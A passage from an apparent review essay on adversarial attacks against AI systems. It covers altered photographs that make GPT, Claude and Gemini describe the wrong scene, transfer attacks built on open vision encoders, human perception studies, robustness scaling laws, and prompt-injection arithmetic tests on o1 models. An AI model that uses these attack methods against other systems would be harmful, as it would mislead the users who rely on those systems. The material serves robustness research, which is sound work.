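These results favour the separate-problem reading's prediction that ordinary errors become rarer as systems improve. They are weaker evidence of how many natural failures remain, because photographs chosen for fooling ResNet-50 in 2019 do not reliably show what fools a model from 2025. Finding the newer model's blind spots would require a new search for photographs that it gets wrong.

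## Altered images that fool large vision models

An attacker can take almost any photograph and alter it until a vision model fails. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using a procedure that looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choosing. AlexNet, an influential image classifier, labelled a random selection of their altered photographs "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

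Their tests on handwritten digits show how different these changes are from ordinary noise. A classifier still got about half the digits right when random noise made them hardly readable, but it got none right after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong. Images altered to fool one small network also caused another to misclassify 20% of them, while stronger random noise caused that second network no errors.

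The noise result favours the separate-problem reading, since anyone is unlikely to come across such an image by accident. But the team also found that some images altered to fool one network fooled others trained on entirely separate sets of digits. This suggests that the weakness comes from something the networks learn in common rather than a flaw in one of them.

### How vision models compare with people

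It is less clear that vision models are superhuman than that KataGo is, because vision has no direct contest like a game of Go to show who is stronger. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, write that networks had by then matched people on many image classification tests, including ImageNet, and had beaten them on some. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that ImageNet has categories such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever" that most people may not be able to identify. A network can therefore outscore a person partly because it knows categories that the person doesn't.

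Some networks now also handle certain kinds of image noise better than people do, though they still make systematically different errors, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023).

People also supply the correct answers for everyday objects, so a model can agree with them that a photograph shows a dog, but it cannot be more right than they are. The failures below therefore come from systems that name common things roughly as well as people do, which is a weaker claim than the one about Go.

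### Attacks on commercial models

Commercial multimodal models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, accept images as well as text and can describe a picture. Recent attacks try to make them give a specific wrong description. The attacker chooses two unrelated photographs and alters the first to try to make the model describe it as if it were the second.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, fooled commercial vision models without access to their weights. They altered images using open vision networks, then submitted them to the commercial models. No colour value changed by more than 16 of 255 levels, twice the common limit of 8. On a set of 100 images, the attack succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and 94% against o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.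 The success rate was 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and only 29% and 37% against two Claude models.

Smaller changes were less effective. With a limit of 8, the success rate was 82% against GPT-4o, 46% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a limit of 4, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%.

The researchers counted an attack as a success if it scored above 0.3 for similarity. To get this score, they had the attacked model describe both the altered image and the target photograph, and a language model rated how similar the two descriptions were. They also gave each target photograph several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked which of them appeared in the description of the altered image. For GPT-4o, at least one keyword matched in 82% of cases, more than half matched in 54%, and all of them matched in 13%. At least 13 of the 95 successes against GPT-4o matched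 no keywords. The attack reliably moved the descriptions towards the target, but it reproduced the whole scene much less often than it met the threshold for success.

Li and colleagues tested an older attack in the same way, and it scored 2% or less against all three models in the comparison. Unrelated descriptions therefore rarely pass the threshold, so chance resemblance does not explain the results.

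### Tests of newer models

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger attack on much newer models. They used 1,000 pairs of photographs per model, kept the limit of 16 levels, and again had no access to the models' internals. They asked each model to describe the image in at most 25 words. They raised the similarity score needed for success to 0.5, which they take to mean that the two descriptions share a main subject.

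The table compares the two studies. The rates are not like for like, because the attacks, images and thresholds differ.

| Study | Model | Similarity needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | Above 0.3 | 95% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Above 0.3 | 95% |
| Li and colleagues | o1 | Above 0.3 | 94% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Above 0.3 | 78% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.3 | 29% |
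| Li and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Above 0.3 | 37% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 0.5 or more | 69.6% |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 or more | 82.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5 or more | 77.6% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5 or more | 61.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 or more | 75.6% |
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.5 or more | 81.2% |

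Jia and colleagues tested the last three models, which are the newest, in August 2026. The GPT and Claude models were somewhat harder to fool than earlier models from the same companies, and the Gemini model was slightly easier. All three still gave a description close to the attacker's target for most of the images.

Jia and colleagues also ran Li's attack on the models from before August. It succeeded on 28.5% of images against GPT-5.5, far below the 95% that Li's team had reported for older GPT models. The stricter threshold accounts for some of this drop, and GPT-5.5 may also be harder to fool. The success rate rose against Claude, whose models had resisted the attack best in 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 was the easiest of the six models to fool, at 53.5%. The stricter threshold cannot explain this increase, but one possible reason is that Jia and colleagues prepared the images on five open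 networks, while Li's team had used three.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports similar results for a different attack, which succeeded 69.2% of the time against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% of the time against Claude 4.7. So the high success rates against recent Claude models do not depend on one method.

Altered images can make large vision models confuse dissimilar things. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. All three models described an altered image of a panda as a dog, one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings, and one of a dog in terms of craft and sewing tools. These are selected examples of successful attacks, so they don't show how often attacks succeed.

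Standard ways of cleaning an image before the model receives it help only partly. Jia and colleagues tried six of them, including JPEG compression and smoothing, on 100 pairs of photographs. Without cleaning, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average across six commercial models. With cleaning, the rate ranged from 80.3% for JPEG compression to 58.7% for a network trained to remove adversarial changes.

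The 85.5% success rate shows the risk of relying on a small sample. The same attack on the same six models succeeded on only 75.0% of the full 1,000 pairs. The difference may be partly because the researchers had also used 100 pairs to choose the attack's settings.

### Reasoning does not correct the error

Li and colleagues found no sign that longer reasoning helps multimodal models resist altered images, although more search gave KataGo some protection against the cyclic attack. The image attack succeeded 94% of the time against o1 and 95% against GPT-4o. It succeeded 81% of the time against the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and 78% against the ordinary version. For Claude 3.7, the figures were 35% with reasoning and 37% without. With 100 images per model, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

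Their suggested explanation is that the models reason only in text, and that the reasoning and ordinary versions have similar vision components. If the vision component represents a panda as a dog, further reasoning starts from that mistake. KataGo's search, by contrast, reaches new positions, some of which reveal the danger.

### Why images made on open models fool closed ones

Most multimodal models have a separate vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers for the language model. Images with similar content get similar numbers. Many models use an encoder that someone else trained, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and anyone can download CLIP and several others. An attacker can therefore check how an alteration changes the numbers on open encoders, without querying the commercial model they want to fool.

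This works only if different encoders share some weaknesses. An alteration that exploits a quirk of one encoder often fails on others, but one that moves several different encoders towards "dog" probably relies on something they have in common, which an encoder the attacker has never tested may well share. When Li and colleagues prepared their images on a single open encoder instead of three, success fell by about 40%. Elsayed and colleagues cite similar earlier work on classifiers, in which images that fooled five networks were more likely to fool a sixth.

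Jia and colleagues conclude that multimodal models may inherit the weaknesses of their vision encoders. The companies do not publish the details of their encoders, so outsiders can't confirm this for any particular model. But the transfer of attacks between models is good evidence that their encoders respond to similar features. Unrelated flaws could cause two models to misread a damaged picture, but they are unlikely to make both models see the object the attacker chose, such as elephants in a picture of a pizza.

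Li and colleagues found that in around 20% of failed attacks by earlier methods, the commercial models gave vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The alterations had some effect but did not convey anything definite in place of the original image. Successful alterations contained finer detail from the target photograph, concentrated in the most important parts of the picture.

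Elsayed and colleagues also noticed that, in older attacks, changes that work across many networks or viewing angles often look more meaningful to people. For example, a well-known printed patch that makes classifiers answer "toaster" looks somewhat like a toaster. If the most transferable changes contain features of the object the attacker wants the model to name, people might respond to them as well.

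### Altered images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tested altered images on 38 people. They designed the alterations to fool ten networks at once, and gave the networks an extra layer that blurred each image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of vision. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels. People could notice this on the screen, but someone with time to look would still see the same thing in the picture.

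Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that limited further processing. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between dog and cat, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

Any alteration makes a picture harder to recognise, so more mistakes alone would prove little. The researchers therefore also showed pictures in which only the alteration was flipped upside down, which kept its strength and general texture but separated it from the parts of the photograph it was designed for. The flipped alteration changed the answers of two networks that were not used to design it less than 1.5% of the time, while the original alteration fooled them between 57% and 89% of the time.

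People were also less accurate with the proper version than with the upside-down version. This was true of 22 of 35 people on dogs and cats, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on the vegetables. Veerabadran and colleagues, whose first experiment has the same design and numbers of participants, report that errors increased by between 4 and 9 percentage points. They report an average difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66).

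In another test, both available answers were wrong. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between dog and cat. In all three groups, they chose the answer favoured by the alteration more often than chance. An alteration that only made the picture harder to recognise would not have favoured one wrong answer over the other. The bias was statistically significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

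With unlimited time, people generally named the objects correctly, though the alterations may still have had a small effect. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test on 50 people without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright alteration and 8.9% with the upside-down one. They acknowledge that alterations this large may have covered up important parts of the animals.

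### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, challenged the common view that such errors show how "alien" machine vision is. They asked people to "think like a machine" and guess which label a network had given an image. Most of their eight experiments had 200 participants.

A computer generated many of the images from scratch, rather than by altering photographs, so that a network would confidently classify them as objects. One was a golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". In the first experiment, people chose between AlexNet's label and a random one, and picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. In other experiments, people chose from 48 labels, and Zhou and Firestone report that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

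Dujmović and colleagues object that this last figure measures how many people agreed with the network at all, not how much they agreed. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing gives one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. Someone guessing at random has a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so this method would count about 45% of random guessers as agreeing. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the images.

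Dujmović and colleagues therefore recalculated the results as average agreement per image.

| Images | Task | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Generated patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Generated patterns | Guess the network's label from 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Generated patterns | Say what the image is, from 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
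| Patterns like television static | Match a label to one of eight images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Guess the network's digit from nine | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Views of altered 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

People beat chance in every experiment, but usually disagreed with the network when they had many options. A few images produced much of the agreement. One pattern that the network labelled "chainlink fence" does look like a chainlink fence. People may have done well on photographs with an altered patch because the patches sometimes look like tiny versions of the wrong object, as the makers of those images had noticed.

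Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether people were choosing labels based on simple features such as colour. One pattern contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it a volcano. The researchers offered people "volcano" alongside lighter, missile and table lamp, which might all have such a curve. Over ten images, people's agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. Guessing would give 25%. The network was more than 99% confident in its labels with all 1,000 categories available.

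These results support a narrower claim than the title of Zhou and Firestone's paper suggests. People can often see why a network might have given its answer, once they know what the answer could be. But a feature that gives people only a hint is enough for the network to give an answer with almost complete confidence.

### Small changes with unlimited time

Neither study settles whether people respond to the small alterations, resembling harmless noise, that first made adversarial examples surprising. Elsayed and colleagues used large changes and very brief exposure, and most of Zhou and Firestone's images were obviously strange. Veerabadran and colleagues used changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked.

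Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and answered a question such as "Which looks more like a cat?" Both copies clearly showed the same thing, so the photograph gave no reason to prefer either. The comparison could therefore detect an influence from the alterations that was too weak to change what anyone would call the picture.

Three experiments, each with about 390 people, ruled out different explanations:

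- In one, the photograph really did show a cat, for example, and the copies differed in whether the alteration made networks more or less sure of this. The question was natural, but the alteration might simply have sharpened or blurred the animal.
- In another, the photograph showed something else. One copy had an alteration towards "cat" and the other had the same alteration flipped from left to right. This matched the strength of the changes but not necessarily how visible they were.
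- In the last, one copy had an alteration towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants' choices depended on which of the two they had to look for, so they were not just picking the more distorted copy.

In all three experiments, people chose the networks' answer more often than the 50% expected if they had no preference. Averaged over the four sizes of change, they chose it about 54% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the other two. This preference grew with the size of the change, but it was detectable even at 2 levels, with an effect size of about 0.2.

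People in the last experiment had to answer an odd question, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat, and choosing one does not mean that they saw a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single pictures and asked what they were, people made few mistakes even at 16 levels, the same limit as in the attacks on GPT, Claude and Gemini. The pictures and alterations were different, so the comparison is not direct, but it suggests that changes of this size leave most of people's answers unchanged.

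Some types of network also appear closer to human vision than others, including in the errors they make. In a further experiment, 396 people compared images altered using a convolutional network with images altered using a transformer. They chose the transformer's version as more like the intended object about 61% of the time. Like people, the transformer relied more on shape than the convolutional network did, and its changes followed the edges of objects more closely.

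### How alien the failures are

In the experiments, the alterations pushed people in the same direction as the networks, with both brief and unlimited viewing and across several controls. Alterations that were meaningless to people would have made recognition harder without favouring any particular answer. The results therefore count against the strongest form of the claim, that people and networks have nothing in common in how they respond to these images.

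The effect is much smaller in people, though. In the experiment with two competing alterations, people chose the answer that the alteration favoured on 52% of trials at 2 levels, while a neural network chose it on 85.3%. If people and networks answer at random except when the alteration determines their choice, it determines 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's, roughly 18 times the share. Inattentive participants would pull the human figure towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

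They describe the difference as one of balance between strong and weak signals. An altered photograph of a bear contains a strong signal for "bear" and a weak one for "truck". Both people and networks respond to the weak signal, but people nearly always answer "bear". A network can answer "truck" with high confidence.

This makes the cause of the failure less foreign to human vision than it looks, but the failure is just as serious. A person who finds one picture of a bear very slightly more truck-like than another still knows that it shows a bear, whereas GPT-5.5 misidentified the subject entirely when it described a pizza as elephants. No study has tested people on the images that fooled the commercial models, so it is unknown whether they would lean even slightly towards elephants.

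*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical discussion from 2020, describes an experiment in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified new natural photographs well. The patterns in the adversarial images must therefore carry some real information about objects. The paper also discusses whether people would use these patterns if they could recognise them. If they would, part of the difference between people and networks may be that networks use evidence people cannot easily see, rather than that they respond to nonsense.

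The human results may also understate how vulnerable people are. As with Go champions, nobody can copy a person and search the copy for weaknesses, so every alteration in these experiments was designed using neural networks and had to transfer to people. The comparison of 52% with 85.3% is partly fair, because the network tested was not used to design the alterations either. But it was still a neural network, so it was probably more similar than people are to the networks that were used.

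Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether people with time to look are fundamentally more robust or just as vulnerable to alterations that nobody yet knows how to make. If people are more robust, the reason may be that the brain sends signals backwards and sideways between its visual areas, while most of these networks only pass them forwards. Veerabadran and colleagues cite one step towards alterations that fool people, a study that trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys and used it to alter pictures. People and monkeys both responded as the network predicted, but the changes were easy to see. Nobody in these studies produced a small alteration that makes a person with time to look mistake a panda for a dog.

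## Whether scale and computing power bring robustness

The two readings imply different outcomes as AI systems grow. Developers can scale up a system by making the model larger, training it on more data, using more computing for adversarial training, or letting the model do more computing before each answer. KataGo's extra visits, an example of the last method, improved its play much faster than its resistance to the cyclic attack. Attackers can use more computing too, so a stronger defence may still fall behind.

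### Failure rates and the cost of an attack

Calling a model "more robust" can mean that it fails less often, that an attacker needs more resources to make it fail, or that it has no failures left to find.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to 1 in 1,000 possible wordings of a question, and its developers reduce this to 1 in 10,000. Someone who asks the question once is now a tenth as likely to get a wrong answer. An attacker with a copy of the model can try one wording after another. If f is the failure rate and n is the number of wordings tried at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

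1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1,000 tries, the improvement cuts the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 63% to about 10%. With 50,000 tries, the chance is still above 99%. An attacker now needs about ten times as many tries, which may deter some people, but the attack still works for anyone who can make that many. Real attackers also do better than random guessing because they can learn from each attempt.

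Tests alone cannot show that no failures remain. That would take a proof covering every input the attacker is allowed to use.

### How researchers measure robust accuracy

Researchers measure an image classifier's robust accuracy by attacking every image in a test set and counting those the model still gets right. A better attack might succeed on more images, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

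The usual attack, projected gradient descent, moves every colour value a small step in the direction that increases the model's error, resets any value that passes the limit to the limit, and repeats. With steps of 2 levels and a limit of 8, a ten-step attack can change direction several times to correct earlier steps. AutoAttack, the standard test, combines four attacks, including improved versions of this one.

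Many defences have looked strong only because they disrupted the attacks used to test them. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to a multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect on the output, so the attack gets no information about which changes would help. But the attacker can remove the rounding step, find an alteration that fools the underlying network, and check whether it still works with the rounding restored. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence. Even AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that isn't tailored to each defence, found lower robustness than the original papers had reported for almost every defence in one large re-test.

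RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, therefore excludes defences that behave randomly or run an optimisation procedure on each image, unless they come with a mathematical guarantee. Such defences often make the attack's calculations harder without removing the errors. RobustBench's maintainers also invite adaptive attacks, since developers could tune a new defence to withstand AutoAttack.

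*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many defences against adversarial attacks, on research into adversarial robustness: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

### A scaling law for defended classifiers

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether more computing would solve the problem on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as horse, ship and frog. They used adversarial training, which looks for the network weights w that minimise

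average over images x of [maximum over permitted changes d of error(w, x + d)]

Finding the inner maximum requires running the attack again for every training image. With a ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the team produced up to 300 million more with image generators. They trained networks of eight sizes on varying amounts of this data and fitted a formula to the results. If the generated images were as good as real ones, the formula would be

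loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of training images. The loss combines errors on ordinary and altered images. For real generators, the formula adds a penalty that depends on the quality of their images.

Given the exponents, doubling the size of the network reduces the first term by only about 15%, and doubling the data reduces the second by about as much. With 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.14 and 0.48. Most of the loss is in the last term, which neither a larger network nor more data can reduce.

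The team converts losses into robust accuracy with a fitted straight line:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

In the example, this gives about 74%. If the network and the data grew without limit, only the 0.48 would remain, and robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level would take around 10^30 calculations, hundreds of millions of times what their best model used. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

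Their best model correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of images under attacks limited to 8/255. The previous record under attack was 71.07%. The formula also led them to train a smaller network on more data, which beat an earlier leading model by about one percentage point with the same amount of computing and less than a third of the parameters.

The ceiling is much less certain than these results. It depends on a formula fitted to one family of convolutional networks, all trained in much the same way, and extrapolated far beyond the data. A different design or training method could raise the ceiling or allow models to approach it faster.

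### The same altered images shown to people

Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether people could do better than the predicted ceiling. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered images that their best model got wrong, and were right on about 64% of them on average. GPT-4 was right on 44%. If the three people also correctly classified every image the model got right, they would average 90.46% on the full test, very close to the formula's ceiling.

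The alterations changed what some of the pictures seemed to show. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the people and GPT-4 could not reliably see the labelled object in them. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One altered horse looked like a dog. These people had no time limit, so small alterations can fool people even when they are not rushed, at least on very small and blurry pictures.

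An adversarial example must, by definition, leave the correct answer unchanged, so these 727 images should not count against the network. Without them, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. Invalid images cannot explain the remaining 17-point gap.

The human score is unreliable because it comes from only three people, all members of the research team and too familiar with the test. The comparison also favours people, because the attack targeted only the network. The close match between the human score and the formula's ceiling could be a coincidence.

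### The best results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows the best results on small images and on ImageNet. The limits differ, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

| Images | Permitted change | Model | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues' best, 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | MeanSparse, top of RobustBench | 75.28% | 93.6% |
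| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L, a transformer | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | AdvXL | 71% | 83.9% |

The MeanSparse figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 defended models from RobustBench with undefended ones. The best undefended models score 99.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 91.0% on ImageNet. On each dataset, defended models score about 8 points lower on average than undefended networks of the same or similar design. Making a model more robust therefore tends to make it less accurate on ordinary images, which weakens the case that one kind of progress will improve both robustness and accuracy.

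The CIFAR-10 record has risen by less than two points since Bartoldson's study, and none of the 98 models that Bunzel compared from that leaderboard is more recent than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have lost interest in the test.

AdvXL, which Zaremba and colleagues describe, is the clearest case of scale helping on ImageNet. It has about a billion parameters, five times as many as Swin-L, and was trained on about five billion examples. Its makers report a gain of more than 10 points over earlier work. Because they increased the model, the data and the adversarial training together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. AdvXL still misclassifies 29% of images when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 4 levels, compared with about 16% without an attack.

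### Robust classifiers still disagree with people

Robust accuracy measures only how well a network handles small changes to particular photographs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for another kind of failure in adversarially trained networks. They used an image generator that can blend two categories, such as a lion and a race car, and searched for pictures that two robust classifiers confidently placed in different categories of the pair. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two categories, with no time limit.

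The four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make them disagree with another model, which is about chance. The majority choice of other people matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' low average follows from the design, because when two models give opposite answers to a two-option question, exactly one of them agrees with the person. However, none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

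A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training had not led these networks to draw the lines between categories where people do. This is good evidence that uneven ability persists, although the pictures came from a deliberate search and look less natural than photographs.

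### Larger language models under attack

Text has no natural equivalent of a limit on colour values, so researchers restrict where an attacker can add words and how many. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) let the attacker add a short string of text to each input. The team, which included Tseng and Gleave from the KataGo studies, tested two families of models on six classification tasks, such as detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and saying whether one word was longer than another.

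An attack counted as a success if the model was right before the text was added and wrong afterwards. The main attack adds ten tokens (words or parts of words) and uses the model's weights to improve them step by step, separately for each input.

Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On comparing word lengths, size made no clear difference to the attack's success, even though accuracy without an attack rose from about 88% to 96%. That last result fits well with the view that robustness is a separate problem from ability.

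Adversarial training worked much more consistently. In each round, the team attacked 200 more examples and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image studies. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness.

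Some of this protection carried over to attacks the models had not trained on. Models trained against the main attack also resisted a weaker one. When the attacker placed the added text shortly before the end of the input instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones gained less. Larger models therefore seem to learn something more general than the examples they trained on, but no model was reliably protected when the text came at the beginning.

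Howe and colleagues also measured how the computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on the spam task rises as the defender uses more computing for adversarial training. In every model, when the defender's computing doubled, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep the same success rate. The attacker therefore gains if both sides double their computing.

As models get larger, though, the whole curve moves in the defender's favour. The team suggests that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computing power than defending it. The model would still have failures that attackers could find by using more computing power.

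### More reasoning before each answer

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-author of the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples, led an OpenAI study of whether longer reasoning helps models resist attacks. His team gave o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, arithmetic and mathematics problems along with an attacker's text, which was in a marked section that the models were instructed to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7.

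One attack filled the section with many example problems answered the way the attacker wanted. Another used a second language model, which had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. The success rate of both attacks generally fell towards zero as the target model did more reasoning. None of the models had adversarial training on these tasks, and the researchers changed only the amount of reasoning.

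In some tests, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful. The attacker's instruction was to multiply the answer by 7, which takes some work, so a model that reasons very briefly may fail to do it even if it is fooled. With more reasoning the model can follow the instruction, and with still more it correctly ignores it.

The team also used the model's weights to construct artificial inputs that need not match any real word, an attack that real users could not carry out through the normal interface. More reasoning helped the model resist this attack in nearly all tasks, but enough of these inputs still beat the model. When the team put no limit on the size of the inputs, the success rate of the attack soon approached 100%.

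Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, and so made it easier to attack, but had less effect on o1-preview. Other runs went on unusually long without making progress. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of typical length. More reasoning therefore helps on average, but not in every case.

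In these experiments, the models failed less often against the attacks the team tried. Results against an attacker limited to 25 attempts are weak evidence of how the models would fare against one who can make 50,000, and the researchers state that the models are not unbreakable.

Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning also improved o1's accuracy on altered photographs, whereas Li and colleagues found no benefit for commercial models. But the tasks differed. Zaremba's team gave the model a list of possible labels and used images designed to fool Google's Bard, while Li's team asked for descriptions. o1's accuracy on the unaltered versions also rose, so some of the gain may come from better recognition rather than robustness.

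*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computing per answer helps most when a model is already fairly robust. It proposes that this is because the attacked input then resembles what the model learned in training. If so, reasoning cannot replace adversarial training, but a modest amount of adversarial training could make later reasoning more useful.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

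Added text can mislead a language model even when nobody has searched for the most effective wording. Researchers insert sentences that sound relevant to a mathematics problem but don't affect the answer. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, places extra angles, lengths or theorems between the facts of a problem and the final question, without changing the original sentences.

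In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bengali, two such sentences lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. *DAGGER* (2026), also in Bengali, found a much larger effect on a small model. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Models trained to reason did better but still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, and they used about five times as many tokens as standard models.

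The mistakes seem to involve the added sentences. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined a small reasoning model on very easy problems with irrelevant sentences added. One problem, about having a cat and a dog, included a sentence on the probability that the cat weighs 325 grams. When the model answered wrongly, it gave the irrelevant words much more weight in its internal calculations than when it answered correctly. This is a correlation, so the extra weight could be a result of the model's confusion rather than its cause.

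A model can also build its reasoning on irrelevant information. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason generally mentioned irrelevant parts of a picture more often than the models they were based on, especially in wrong answers. In Zaremba's arithmetic tests, by contrast, the instructions specified exactly which text to ignore. In ordinary use, models more often have to work out for themselves what is irrelevant, which is harder.

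Failures caused by irrelevant details support the view that uneven ability persists more directly than optimised attacks do, because a real problem could easily contain an unnecessary number. But irrelevant details can also lead people to make mistakes, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show a weakness that people lack.

### How far the trends reach

In the table, "closure" means a trend towards failures that are fewer or harder to cause, and "persistence" means the weakness remains despite greater scale or computing power.

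| What grew | Where researchers measured it | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Size of language models, without adversarial training | 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters | Mixed, depending on the task |
| Size and data of defended image classifiers | 6 to 316 million parameters, 5 to 100 million images | Slow closure, with a predicted ceiling near 90% |
| Adversarial training of language models | Classifiers of up to 11.6 billion parameters | Closure in failure rates, but attackers gain if both sides double spending |
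| Reasoning before each answer, against injected text | o1-mini and o1-preview | Closure in most arithmetic tests |
| Reasoning, against irrelevant sentences | Standard and reasoning models on Bengali problems | Partial closure, with losses of 14 to 20 points |
| Adversarial training, judged by agreement with people | 17 robust ImageNet classifiers | Persistence |

The evidence that blind spots close is strongest where developers train against attacks or the model has information about which text to distrust, roughly as the separate-problem reading predicts. But image classifiers still divide categories differently from people after the same adversarial training, and large errors remain on problems with irrelevant sentences even with longer reasoning. None of the studies shows a model without failures.

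Most of these measurements also come from models much smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026. The August 2026 attacks on commercial vision models come closest to a test at current scale, and they succeeded on most images. They allowed changes of up to 16 levels, four times the ImageNet limit, and the companies have not said how much adversarial training on images their models received. The high success rates could mean that such training fails at this scale, or that nobody has seriously tried it.

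## Theories of why strong systems keep weak points

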